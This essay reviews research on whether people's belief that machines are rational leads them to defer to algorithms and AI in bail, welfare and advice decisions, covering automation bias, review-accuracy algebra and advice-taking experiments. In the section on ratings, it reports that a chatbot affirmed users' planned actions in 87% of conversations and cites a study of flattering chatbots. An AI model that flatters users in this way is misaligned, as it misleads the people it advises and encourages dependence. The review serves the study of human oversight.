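# How Beliefs About Machine Rationality Lead People to Hand Critical Decisions to AI

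## The question and the terms it needs

Courts, hospitals, lenders and welfare offices use computer systems to help decide who waits for trial at home, who gets treatment and who gets a loan or benefits. Many people regard these systems as more rational than human officials because they believe a machine applies the same rule to everyone, without anger or favouritism. Psychologists, engineers and lawyers have long worried that this belief leads people to hand important decisions to machines and then stop checking the results. But people also rely on machines for other reasons, some of them good.

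### Four degrees of machine involvement

In August 2018 police in Fayette County, Kentucky, arrested a man named Keith White for possession of cocaine and marijuana, two traffic violations and a gun charge. Judge Megan Thornton set bail at $7,500, which White had to put up if he wanted to wait for his trial at home. He could not pay, and he spent the next 83 days in jail. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, uses the case to show that bail rests on a forecast. The judge has to guess whether the defendant will come back to court and stay out of trouble in the meantime, and an algorithm built on thousands of past cases can often guess better. (An algorithm here is any fixed procedure that turns inputs into an output. It need not be clever.)

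In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, the economist Alex Albright (2025) sorts decisions like this one into four settings by how much they rely on the algorithm. Kentucky has used each of the four at some time.

Its judges began receiving an algorithm's predictions in 1976. In the version that took effect in March 2011, a court officer answered twelve questions about the defendant and added up points, to a maximum of 24. For example, a defendant got seven points if the new charge came while another case was pending, and two for not having had a verified local address for at least the past year. A total of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 or more high. The judge saw the category and decided what to do with it.

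In June 2011 the legislature added a recommendation that judges not require money bail from defendants at low or moderate risk. The risk calculation stayed the same, but judges now had the legislature's view of what those categories should lead to.

The binding rule came last, in a programme called Administrative Release that the state phased in between 2013 and 2017. *No Money Bail, No Problems?* (Albright, 2025) studied its effects. People arrested for certain non-violent, non-sexual misdemeanours were released without bail and without a judge reviewing the case if they had a risk score below 8 on a newer scale of 2 to 12. About a fifth of all cases qualified. The rule was more lenient than the judges it replaced, who had been granting that kind of unconditional release to only 19.8% of the people who would have qualified. The programme raised the figure by about 50 percentage points. Total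 hours in detention fell by 43%, while missed court dates rose by 3.3 percentage points.

Administrative Release was a *delegation*, a deliberate choice to let the machine decide. *Handover* is broader and covers any shift of a decision from a person to a machine, whether formal or only in practice. A judge who keeps full legal power but signs whatever recommendation appears on the form has handed over the decision as much as Kentucky did by court order, even though nobody had to choose the handover. The formal degree of involvement is therefore a poor guide to who is really deciding.

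### The claim and its rivals

The claim under test has three steps. People choose machines to decide or advise because they think machines are rational. They then stop checking the machines, and after long enough without checking, they lose the ability to check. Each step could hold while the next one fails, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

The process starts with *perceived objectivity*, the belief that a machine judges by facts and rules, without emotion, self-interest or prejudice. This differs from believing that the machine is accurate. A person can think a credit model is fair without thinking it is accurate, and vice versa.

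Researchers disagree about whether the belief leads people to choose machines, and they have a term for each answer. *Algorithm appreciation* means giving more weight to advice because it is said to come from an algorithm rather than a person. *Algorithm aversion* means preferring a human judge or forecaster to an algorithm that does at least as well. Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, point out that people also use "aversion" for cases where nobody knows which does better or where the human does better, and that preferring the human does not seem to be a mistake when the human does better. Algorithm appreciation, too, may or may not be sensible.

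Experimenters usually measure either one using what *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as the judge-advisor framework, in which one party, the "judge", receives advice and decides what to do with it. For numerical estimates, the usual measure is *weight on advice*, which is how far a person moves from their first estimate toward the advice, as a share of the distance between the two. Someone who guesses 100, sees advice of 200 and settles on 150 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. For yes-or-no questions, researchers count how often people switch to the machine's answer.

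*Automation bias* is using a machine's output as a substitute for seeking and weighing the evidence oneself. It leads to *commission errors*, in which a person follows wrong advice, and *omission errors*, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. *Complacency* is reduced monitoring of a machine that has usually been right. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists several reasons people follow wrong advice, which include seeing the system as superior to their own judgement and liking mental shortcuts. The liking for shortcuts does not depend on any belief about machines.

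The chain ends with *human oversight*, a person's real ability to understand, check, correct and stop what a system decides. Signing a form does not count as oversight. Bengio and colleagues cite a clinical study in which doctors' ability to find tumours unaided was about 6% lower after some months of working with AI. They describe the possibility that such losses could add up across institutions as highly speculative for now. That possibility is the worry behind "gradual disempowerment", the idea that people could lose control of their societies through many small handovers.

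At least four other causes produce the same behaviour, and none of them requires anybody to think that machines are rational.

The machine may be more accurate, in which case following it makes sense. Staff may be overloaded and have no time to check. Using the machine may save resources. Kentucky set up Administrative Release so that its judges could focus on riskier cases, and a state can want that without having any view on whether a points table is objective. Following the machine may also protect the decision-maker from blame. McKay notes that a judge's mistake becomes visible only when a released defendant offends or fails to appear, since nobody can observe that a jailed defendant would have come back. A judge who releases a defendant on a recommendation can share the blame with whoever wrote it, which is how Albright interprets the response of Kentucky's judges to the 2011 law.

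The main difficulty is telling these causes apart. An experimenter can show two groups identical advice and tell one group that it came from an algorithm and the other that it came from a person. Accuracy, cost and workload are then equal, so any difference in how the groups respond comes from what they believe about the source (though they may believe the algorithm is more accurate without considering whether it is fair). Such a clean comparison is seldom possible in courts and welfare offices, where several causes often act together. In an experiment with 2,784 people that Bengio and colleagues describe, participants were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when correcting took extra effort, and also when they had more favourable attitudes toward AI. Effort is a rival cause. The attitudes fit the chain better, but participants presumably already held them before the experiment,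 so that result is a correlation.

### Two research traditions

Much of the evidence descends from two bodies of work that started from opposite complaints.

One line of research began with psychologists comparing clinical judgement with statistical formulas. When Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* in 1954, there were about 20 such comparisons, and in every one the formula did at least as well as the clinician. In 1979, Dawes argued in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* that even improper linear models can beat expert intuition. A proper linear model adds up predictors, such as test scores and past grades, using the weights that best predict the outcome, whereas an improper model's weights have not been optimised. Kentucky's points table closely resembles an improper model. Researchers in this line tend to see the human who overrules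 the formula as the problem.

The other tradition is human factors, the study of how people work with equipment. In 1997 the psychologist Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley, an engineer at Honeywell, defined four terms that the field still uses. *Use* is an operator's voluntary switching on or off of automation. *Misuse* is relying on it too much, so that monitoring fails or decisions become biased. *Disuse* is neglecting it, commonly after too many false alarms. *Abuse* is when designers and managers automate a function without regard for how that affects the people left in charge. The factors they named as affecting monitoring include workload, the automation's reliability and consistency, and how clearly it displays its own state. Human factors researchers usually worry about the person who fails to step in, although the term disuse covers the opposite mistake.

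### When following the machine is no mistake

A little algebra shows how both complaints can be right. Suppose a machine gives yes-or-no answers and is right with probability *a*. A reviewer sees every answer and may *override* it, meaning that the final decision departs from the machine's recommendation. With only two possible answers, overriding an error always fixes it and overriding a correct output always spoils it. Let *h* be the share of the machine's errors that the reviewer overrides, and *f* the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer overrides. The accuracy of the final decisions is

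*a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*h*

The left-hand term counts the correct outputs the reviewer leaves alone, and the right-hand term the errors the reviewer fixes. Review improves on the machine only if the errors fixed, (1 − *a*)*h*, outnumber the correct outputs spoiled, *af*. Rearranged, that is

*h*/*f* > *a*/(1 − *a*)

The right side is 3 for a machine that is right 75% of the time, 9 at 90% and 99 at 99%. A reviewer checking the 99% machine has to be 99 times as likely to overrule a given error as a given correct output to break even.

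For example, a benefits office might have 1,000 claims and a machine that decides 900 of them correctly. A fairly good reviewer catches 40% of the machine's errors and wrongly overturns 3% of its correct decisions. She fixes 40 claims and spoils 27, so the office ends with 913 correct decisions, 13 more than the machine alone would give. If the office then buys a machine that is right on 990 claims, and the reviewer's rates stay the same, she fixes 4 claims and spoils about 30. The office ends with roughly 964 correct decisions, 26 fewer than the new machine alone would give. Her ratio of *h* to *f* (40% to 3%) is a little over 13, so her reviews lower the office's accuracy once the machine is right on more than about 93% of claims.

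A reviewer who cannot tell good outputs from bad does even worse. If she overrides a random tenth of the outputs from a machine that is 90% accurate, the accuracy of the final decisions drops to 82%. Her best policy is never to override, which looks like complacency to an observer. For this reason, *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the machine, and separates it from the person's ability to tell one case from another. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses "appropriate reliance" to mean both telling correct advice from incorrect and acting on the difference.

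Real reviewers can fall well short of the break-even ratio. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI whose accuracy the researchers fixed at 75%. Participants overrode correct advice in 20.8% of trials and wrong advice in 9.7%, for a total of 30.5%. They therefore overrode 28% of the correct advice and 39% of the wrong advice, a ratio of about 1.4, when they needed a ratio above 3 to do better than the AI alone. They were right 64% of the time, 11 points less than if they had accepted all the advice.

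Participants who saw only the AI's verdict were right in 61.8% of trials and caught 43.8% of its errors. Those who also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications, with explanations, were right in 66.9% of trials but caught only 35.4% of the errors. They were more accurate because they agreed with the AI more often. The participants were ordinary car buyers (the researchers excluded dealers and appraisers), and professionals might well do better. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat a rise in accuracy as evidence of better checking, or a rise in deference as evidence of worse decisions.

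Whether to review a machine's output depends on the cost of errors and of review as well as on accuracy. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a rule for software that reads financial records. If an output is right with probability *q*, an error costs *L*, review costs *c* and a share *r* of outputs is still wrong after review, then on average accepting the output costs (1 − *q*)*L* and reviewing it costs *c* + *rL*. Review is cheaper when *q* < 1 − *r* − *c*/*L*. If a review costs $20 and leaves 3% of outputs wrong, an office where a mistake costs $1,000 should review any output less than 95% likely to be right. An office using the same software where a mistake costs $100 should review only outputs less than 77% likely to be right.

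Both formulas assume that the machine's accuracy is known and steady, which is the weakest point in the case for never overriding. A programming fault can push *a* far below its usual level for a whole batch of cases, and the break-even ratio falls with it. At 50% accuracy, any reviewer who overrides errors more often than correct outputs improves on the machine alone. Something similar happened at a child-welfare hotline, where a fault sometimes caused call workers to see the wrong risk scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) finds that the workers' decisions tracked the correct scores more closely than the scores they saw. The workers seem to have done this by using other information they had about the case.

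## What people believe about how machines decide

The argument that beliefs about machine rationality lead people to give up oversight starts by assuming that people think machines decide more rationally than humans. Psychologists have tested this assumption by asking people to rate machines and humans, and by having people play small games to see whether the label "AI" changes what they do. The ratings strongly support the assumption, at least for machines in general, but the game results are harder to interpret.

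### Ratings of reason and feeling

In the 1990s, these machines were expert systems, programs that apply if-then rules drawn from specialists' knowledge. *Persuasiveness of expert systems* (Dijkstra, Liebrand and Timminga, 1998) compared how 84 people judged advice from an expert system and from a human adviser when both gave the same arguments. The participants thought the expert system was more objective and more rational. Since the arguments were the same, the difference must have come from what people already believed about computers. Participants also thought a problem was easier when the advice was attributed to an expert system and written as if-then rules. This matters for oversight because people have less reason to check a case they find easy.

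Vijayakumar, Yang and DeFranza (2026), in *Lay belief about AI and its decision-making*, recruited 100 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Half rated how a typical person makes decisions and half how an AI does, on a scale from 1 (feeling) to 9 (reason). The average rating was 4.33 for the person, slightly on the feeling side of the midpoint, and 8.35 for the AI, close to the top of the scale. Ratings of the AI also varied less, with a standard deviation of 0.86 compared with 1.48 for the person.

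On a scale like this, people can't answer that a decision-maker uses plenty of both reason and feeling. In a follow-up, 101 people therefore rated reason and feeling separately for both the AI and the person. The researchers subtracted the reason rating from the feeling rating, giving an index from −8 (all reason) to +8 (all feeling). The AI scored −5.78 and the person +1.68.

These questions still don't distinguish having no feelings from reasoning well. A pocket calculator has no feelings, but that doesn't make it good at judging arguments. The results can differ when people judge the quality of a machine's reasoning. In *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing* (2025), most participants rated human-written texts more favourably than AI-written ones. Their scores for a text's logic were more closely related to their opinion of AI's reasoning ability than to how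 the text was written. Views of machines also vary by task. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026) note in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* that people see machines as more objective or consistent mainly in analytical and predictive work.

People who have just talked to a chatbot rate it as more rational than a human adviser. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants discuss a decision about a charitable donation in a live text chat with either ChatGPT or another participant. Those who talked to ChatGPT rated their adviser as more rational by 0.98 standard deviations, a large effect by the usual conventions in psychology. The higher rating may be partly deserved, because ChatGPT gave facts and reasons more often and wrote about 525 words per conversation, compared with about 65 for the human advisers. Dijkstra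 and colleagues had ruled out that explanation in their study by holding the arguments constant.

The participants also said that the chatbot's advice was closer to what they had already planned to do. The transcripts support this, as the chatbot affirmed the participant's actions in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. People can apparently see an adviser as objective even when it usually agrees with them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), a study of chatbots that flatter their users, researchers searched participants' written comments for descriptions of the AI as objective or neutral and found examples such as praise for guidance "free from bias". A person who thinks a machine is impartial may therefore be reacting to its tone, or simply to the fact that it is a machine.

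### The machine heuristic

The communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar uses the term *machine heuristic* for a rule of thumb that is roughly "if a machine did it, it must be objective and unbiased." The rule spares people the work of judging each case. Sundar described it in 2008 as part of a theory of how people judge the credibility of online information. According to the theory, a sign on the screen that a machine is at work brings the rule to mind before the person has looked at the content.

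In 2019 Sundar and Jinyoung Kim tested a version of this rule of thumb, that machines are secure and trustworthy, with 160 people making airfare reservations. Participants were more willing to give their credit card details to a machine agent than to a human one. People who already believed strongly in the rule of thumb disclosed more to the machine than people who did not, while the two groups treated the human agent alike. This is better evidence for the role of belief than a simple difference between labels, because it links the behaviour to beliefs participants already held.

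Trusting a machine as a mental shortcut could explain why some people follow its bad advice. In *User agreement with incorrect expert system advice*, Dijkstra (1999) gave 71 people cases in which an expert system was wrong, and 36 of them agreed with it every time. Compared with the 35 who disagreed at least once, they reported less mental effort, remembered less and thought the cases were easier. Dijkstra explained this with the elaboration likelihood model, a theory of persuasion in which people either work through the arguments or go by a surface cue, such as who is giving the advice. He thought those who always agreed had hardly studied the advice and had simply trusted the system.

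These are commission errors, and the pattern fits automation bias. But the participants' own answers determined which of the two groups they were in. Someone who had no opinion about computers and just wanted to finish quickly would also have made little effort, remembered little and agreed with whatever was on the screen. The experiment shows that agreement and low effort go together, but not how much of either comes from a belief in the machine's rationality.

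### Mechanical objectivity

The idea that a procedure is more trustworthy when no human judgement enters it is older than computers. The historians Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison call it *mechanical objectivity*, and in *Objectivity* (2007) they trace its rise among nineteenth-century scientists. One of their examples is the British physicist Arthur Worthington, who studied the splashes made by falling drops. For years he drew the splashes as he saw them in brief flashes of light, and his drawings were symmetrical. When he photographed splashes in 1894, they were lopsided. He realised he had been treating the irregular ones as accidents and drawing an ideal.

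Scientists of the period came to prefer images made by a device with as little human intervention as possible. A photograph could be blurred and less useful to a student than a good drawing, but nobody's hopes or theories had shaped it. Objectivity in this sense meant keeping the observer out of the result, and people were willing to lose some accuracy for it. Similarly, people can see a machine as objective without seeing it as accurate.

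Another historian, Theodore Porter, argues in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that public officials often adopted rules and numbers because outsiders did not trust them. An official who follows a formula can answer accusations of favouritism by pointing to it. The US Army Corps of Engineers, which built dams and waterways, developed increasingly formal methods of weighing costs against benefits as rival agencies and business interests attacked its projects. French state engineers, who were secure and prestigious, could rely much more on their own discretion.

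Porter's argument makes it harder to separate belief in machine rationality from other explanations for why people defer to machines. A judge may use a risk score to avoid blame without thinking it rational, but this works only if other people respect the score. If the public thinks machines are impartial, officials have a reason to use them even if they don't share that belief. An experiment that measures only the decision-maker's beliefs would miss this influence of public belief.

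### The comparison with human bias

Opinions about machines also depend on what people think of the alternative. Florian Stoeckel of the University of Exeter and three colleagues ran an experiment in a YouGov survey of more than 11,000 people in eight European countries. They asked respondents how likely they would be to face discrimination when applying for a public-sector job if AI ran the process, and how likely if human recruiters ran it. Half answered about the AI first and half about the humans first.

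The order in which respondents considered AI and human recruiters affected their answers, according to the University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers*. Those who had just considered the AI were more worried about discrimination by human recruiters, while those who had just considered human recruiters were less worried about the AI. Respondents received no information about how well either performed.

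Stoeckel warns in the University of Exeter's *Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making* that people who want the public to accept AI may talk about the failings of human officials without ever showing that a particular system is fair. The warning seems right. Human recruiters do have biases, and pointing them out is legitimate, but doing so doesn't show that the replacement has fewer. However, the survey measured worry about discrimination, so a respondent who had become less worried about AI might still have wanted a human to make the decision.

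### Bargaining with a machine

Vijayakumar and colleagues looked for an effect on behaviour using the ultimatum game. One player, the proposer, suggests how to divide a sum of money with the other, the responder. If the responder accepts, each player gets the proposed share; otherwise, neither gets anything. A responder who cares only about money should accept any offer above zero, but people often reject low ones.

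The researchers told 630 people that they would play a single round for one dollar, against either another participant or a recently developed AI. Everyone in fact played the responder and received the same offer of 10 cents, with 90 cents for the proposer. Among the 626 people included in the analysis, 49.2% of those told the offer came from an AI accepted it, compared with 37.5% of those told it came from a person.

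Vijayakumar and colleagues think people adopt a more calculating style when they believe their opponent is calculating. To test this, they asked participants after the choice how much the other player had relied on reason and on feeling. They then ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the label's effect on the choice passes through a measured belief. The estimate was 0.17 (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.24). The total effect on the same scale was about 0.24, so the belief would account for roughly two-thirds of it, although effects in this kind of model do not divide exactly.

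The researchers themselves have serious doubts about this analysis. Participants reported their belief after accepting or rejecting the offer, so the choice may have produced the belief. Someone who had just settled for 10 cents might justify it by deciding that the other player had been reasonable. The researchers suggest measuring the belief some days before the game, which would help.

The label may also have changed something other than perceived rationality. A low offer from a person can feel like an insult, whereas an AI may not seem able to insult anyone. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) cites a finding that fits this explanation, in which people saw algorithmic decisions as less driven by bad intentions or self-interest. Rejecting the offer isn't necessarily emotional either, since a responder might calmly give up 10 cents to enforce a norm of fairness. The experiment had no group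 that played against a person described as highly intelligent or unemotional, so it is unclear whether the effect is specific to machines.

The belief was also much weaker in the game than in the abstract ratings. On the index from −8 to +8, the gap between AI and person was 7.46 points when people rated the two in general, but 2.75 after the game, with the AI at −1.27 and the person at +1.48. Nearly all of the change was in the rating of the AI. The comparison is imperfect because the wording differed and the earlier participants rated AI and person side by side, which encourages contrast. Still, it suggests that people agree almost unanimously about a "typical" AI but are much less sure about a specific one that has just offered them a bad deal.

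### A machine that predicts the player's choice

In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) studied whether people act differently when they think an AI has predicted what they will do. Their four experiments, with 1,305 participants in all, build on Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle about prediction and rational choice that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969.

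The player sees two boxes and may take both or only Box B. Box A always contains $1. An AI has supposedly already predicted the player's choice. Box B contains $3 if the AI predicted that the player would take only Box B, and nothing if it predicted that the player would take both. The player does not know the prediction and cannot change what Box B contains.

| Player's choice | AI predicted "only Box B" | AI predicted "both boxes" |
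|---|---|---|
| Only Box B | $3 | $0 |
| Both boxes | $4 | $1 |

Whatever the AI predicted, taking both boxes pays a dollar more than taking only Box B. On the *causal* argument, the player should therefore take both, however accurate they think the AI is. On the *evidential* argument, the player's choice is a clue to what the AI predicted. If the player thinks the AI is right with probability *p*, taking only Box B is worth 3*p* dollars on average, and taking both is worth 1 + 3(1 − *p*). Taking only Box B is therefore better when *p* is above two-thirds. With a perfect predictor, the player would get $3 for taking only Box B and $1 for taking both.

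No AI predicted anything in these experiments, and the researchers told participants nothing about how accurate the supposed AI was. In the first experiment, 41% of people gave up the sure dollar when they thought an AI had made a prediction, compared with 26% when a random wheel had filled the box. In the second, the figures were about 43% for the AI and 15% for a random generator. Some participants in the second experiment first talked with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to make them feel understood and predictable, but the words "AI system" had as much effect without that conversation.

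Across the two experiments, the AI label raised the odds of giving up the dollar by a factor of 3.39 (95% confidence interval 2.45 to 4.70). Odds are the number of people who gave it up divided by the number who kept it, so this does not mean that 3.39 times as many people gave it up. Someone who gave up the dollar got $3 instead of $4 if the AI had predicted "only Box B", and nothing instead of $1 if it had predicted "both boxes". Giving up the dollar lowered average earnings among everyone who saw the AI label by 10.7% under the first prediction and 42.9% under the second.

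Two other results complicate this apparent evidence of faith in machines. A third experiment used three imagined situations with the same structure. In one, a company has predicted whether the participant will interview elsewhere and has already decided whether to hire them based on that prediction. The participant must now accept or decline an interview with another firm. People made the choice equivalent to giving up the dollar in 10.6% of cases when there was no prediction, 26.7% when an AI had made one and 36.6% when a human expert had. Human experts had the larger effect, so people do not defer only to machines.

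People who gave up the dollar and people who kept it had similar beliefs about the AI's accuracy. Both groups thought it was somewhat better than chance. The average estimate was 62% to 63%, below the two-thirds needed to justify leaving Box A behind even under the evidential argument. General attitudes toward AI did not predict the choice either, but people who knew more about AI or liked taking risks were more likely to give up the dollar.

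Naito and Shirado suggest that the groups differed in how much they expected their actual choice to match the one they anticipated making. The more they expected a match, the better evidence their choice would be of the AI's prediction. But the researchers estimated this tendency from the choices it is supposed to explain, rather than measuring it in individuals. Some participants' accounts suggest a simpler possibility, that some of the people who gave up the dollar were apparently trying to outwit the AI and had misread the payoffs, even though everyone had passed a comprehension check. One thought the AI would see them as risk-averse, so they did the opposite of what they thought it would predict. But if the AI had predicted that they would play safe and take both boxes, Box B was empty, and taking it alone would pay nothing.

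The effect persisted even after people had some experience of the AI being wrong. In the last experiment, people played five rounds and learned the outcome after each. For half of them, the AI always predicted "both boxes", so anyone who took only Box B saw the AI fail and earned nothing. In the fifth round, 30.6% still took only Box B, twice the share in the earlier experiment with a random generator. As others switched to taking both boxes, the fixed prediction became right more often, so someone looking only at the AI's record could have concluded that it was improving.

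The game shows that the label can change what people do with real money, even when the machine gives no advice. It is weaker evidence about whether people see AI as objective, because players could believe that an AI could predict their choices without believing that it was fair or reasonable.

### Small stakes and critical decisions

People can rate a machine highly without changing their decisions. In an experiment by Maier and colleagues, participants decided how to divide a £97 lottery prize, if they won it, between themselves and the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity. They gave away £25.80 on average after talking to a chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and these differences were small enough to be due to chance. The chatbot may still have had some influence. When the advisers suggested an amount, the chatbot and the humans suggested nearly the same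 one (£36.70 and £35.90), so trusting the chatbot more would not have led people to a very different donation. But from the ratings alone, a researcher would have expected a much larger effect than the donations showed.

The two games are less like handing a decision to AI than the donation study is. The AI was an opponent in the ultimatum game and a predictor in the box game. The players made every decision themselves and had no case file to check the machine's work against. Participants in Dijkstra's 1999 study were closer to the position of a human overseer, because they received wrong advice and could have rejected it.

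Unlike the players in the games, a judge setting bail has training, knows something about the defendant, and is deciding on someone else's liberty. The judge may also have to defend the decision in public. It is unclear whether these differences mean the games overstate or understate the effect of the label. People might check a machine more carefully when more than 10 cents or a dollar is at stake, which would make the effect smaller than in the games. But fear of a public mistake might make an official score more attractive, which would make the effect larger. The ratings are also hard to apply to judges, because people were thinking of a "typical" AI, while a judge in Kentucky was looking at twelve questions and a points total. Nor can five rounds with two boxes show how a person's attention changes after a machine has been right several hundred times.

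## Experiments on taking advice from algorithms

Belief in machine rationality could affect decisions most directly by changing how much people revise their own answer when a machine suggests a different one. The best-known experiments on advice seem to contradict each other, because some appear to show that people distrust algorithms and others that people prefer them.

### How far people move

In a judge-advisor experiment, a person estimates something, sees advice and then estimates again. The researcher calculates

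weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it. The weight is above 1 if they moved past the advice and negative if they moved away from it. Researchers commonly reset weights above 1 to 1 and negative weights to 0. The weight is undefined when the first guess equals the advice.

If the adviser is one randomly chosen person, the most accurate policy on average is to move halfway from one's own estimate to the adviser's, which is a weight of 0.5. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) summarises earlier research showing that people typically move only 30% to 35% of the way. Someone who gives an algorithm a weight of 0.35 may therefore seem to distrust machines when they would have treated a human adviser the same way. To measure the effect of the source, an experiment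 needs a second group that gets the same advice from a human.

An average weight can also hide large differences between people. A mean of 0.4 could come from everybody moving 40% of the way toward the advice, or from two people in five copying it while the rest ignore it. The second case would be more worrying for oversight.

### The same advice with two labels

Logg and colleagues asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph. Everyone then saw the same advice, 163 pounds, one pound below his true weight. Some read that this was the average estimate of participants in an earlier experiment, and others read that an algorithm had calculated it from such estimates. Both descriptions were true, because the researchers had averaged 415 earlier guesses and averaging is a simple algorithm. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it fully), participants gave it an average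 weight of 0.45 when they thought it came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they thought it came from people.

The difference appeared again in other tasks:

| Task | Participants | Human source | Weight on human advice | Weight on algorithm's advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A man's weight | 202 | Average of earlier participants | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Chart positions of ten songs | 215 | Average of 275 people | 0.21 | 0.37 |
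| How a stranger would rate a possible date | 286 | 48 people | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| A man's weight, repeated | 102 | One other participant | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| A person's age | 671 | One participant picked at random from 314 | 0.24 | 0.34 |

The dating experiment had the most surprising result. Participants read about a man or woman, saw a photograph of someone that person might date, and predicted how attractive and funny the first person would find the second and how much they would enjoy dinner together. The researchers showed this experiment to 119 academics, most of them reached through a mailing list for specialists in judgement and decision making, and asked them to predict the results. On average the academics expected participants to give human advice 0.14 more weight than the algorithm's, but participants gave it about 0.11 less.

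In most of these experiments, participants saw only one kind of adviser, so they might have preferred a person if given a choice. When the researchers repeated the weight-guessing task, they let another 52 people pick their adviser, and 39 picked the algorithm.

The age experiment fits less well with the idea that people surrender their judgement to machines. Participants knew that the human advice came from one person and that the algorithm had drawn on the estimates of all 314. They should have given the person's advice a weight of about 0.5 and the algorithm's a weight close to 1, but they gave 0.24 and 0.34. They used the algorithm's advice more than the person's, but still much too little. Algorithm appreciation in these experiments meant that people discounted advice less when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a person.

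The label did affect how sure people felt, which matters because people who feel surer have less reason to check their answers. In the first experiment, participants estimated the chance that their answer was within ten pounds of the truth. Their average estimate rose from 71% to 80% after advice labelled as coming from an algorithm, and from 71% to 75% after the same advice labelled as coming from people.

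It is less clear what participants believed about the algorithm. When Logg and colleagues asked 226 people to define "algorithm", 42% described mathematics or calculation and 26% a step-by-step procedure, which fits the view of machines as reasoners. But the confidence questions in these experiments were about accuracy, so the results don't show that perceived objectivity had a separate effect.

### After people see the machine err

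*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) probably contributed to the academics' wrong prediction. Other researchers often cite it as proof that people distrust algorithms, but its finding is narrower. In the first of five studies, 361 people acted as admissions officers and predicted how well real business students had done compared with their classmates, using eight facts about each student, such as test scores and interview quality. A statistical model made predictions from the same facts.

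Some participants first saw 15 of the model's predictions alongside the true results. Some made 15 predictions of their own and then saw the results, some did both, and some skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine their bonus for ten more students. The bonus was a dollar for each prediction within five percentiles of the true result.

Relying on the model was worth $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for participants' own forecasts. Yet people who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it than those who had not. This was true even of those who had seen it outperform them, who made up 610 of the 741 people shown both sets of forecasts across the five studies. Confidence in the model fell from about 3.1 to 2.6 on a five-point scale, while seeing their own larger errors barely affected participants' confidence in themselves.

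Dietvorst and colleagues found the same pattern when people ranked US states by number of airline passengers, a task in which human errors were almost twice as large as the model's. In the larger of two such studies, participants who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got only six. They expected to get about 17 exactly right themselves, while people actually got about two.

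A strong belief in machines may therefore discourage people from handing decisions to them as well as encourage it. People who expect a machine to be nearly perfect will adopt it readily, but may drop it after making errors that any forecaster makes. However, disappointment that the model was imperfect doesn't fully explain the result. Among people who still thought the model more likely than themselves to be exactly right, 63% of those who had not seen it perform bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had. "Abandoning" the algorithm can also be an overstatement, since more than half of the people in this group who had seen it perform still bet on it.

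Participants also thought the model was better at weighing information consistently and that humans were better at learning from mistakes. This might explain why they forgave their own errors more easily than the model's, since a model that never learns seems likely to repeat its errors.

### Why the two sets of results agree

Participants in the experiments on algorithm appreciation never saw the algorithm's record. Before seeing any forecasts, Dietvorst's participants also preferred the model or were about evenly split. Both sets of results therefore fit the same pattern, in which people tend to accept an algorithm they know little about and lose confidence in it once they see its mistakes.

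People's willingness to rely on an algorithm also depends on the alternative. Logg and colleagues reused the airline task, gave 403 people no information about past performance, and had them choose whether the model's estimate or a person's would determine their bonus. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the model, compared with 66% when it was their own. Both groups had about the same confidence in the model, but people had more confidence in themselves than in a stranger. Some of what looks like distrust of machines is therefore trust in oneself, but not all of it, because Dietvorst and colleagues also found that seeing the model's errors made people less likely to choose it when the alternative was a stranger's forecast.

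This makes feedback important outside the laboratory. A judge never learns whether a defendant held in jail would have come back to court, and an official who rejects a claim may never hear that the claimant was eligible. In such jobs, a machine can keep its initial good reputation however many mistakes it makes. But a sales manager who sees last month's forecast next to the actual sales may, like Dietvorst's participants, give up on a good model too soon.

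Professionals may behave differently from the public. Logg and colleagues compared 301 people recruited online with 70 people who worked in US national security. Both groups guessed the man's weight and estimated the probability that Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016, that a Western government would impose sanctions over a cyber attack that year, and that Britain would formally start to leave the European Union by July 2017. The online participants gave more weight to advice when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm. The professionals gave little weight to advice from either source, and their forecasts after algorithmic advice were less accurate than those of the online participants.

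The professionals' loss of accuracy doesn't establish that professionals generally do worse by trusting themselves, because the experiment had only three questions and one very bad piece of advice. The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no event is twice the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (0 for no, 1 for yes), so 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. The advice scored 0.08 on Tesla, 0.42 on Britain and 1.55 on sanctions, where it gave a 12% chance to an event that happened on 29 December. Its average was 0.68, worse than the 0.5 someone would have scored by answering 50% every time. The experiment does suggest that experience makes people harder to persuade, which would protect them when a machine is wrong, but trials with doctors test that case far more directly.

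### A small amount of control

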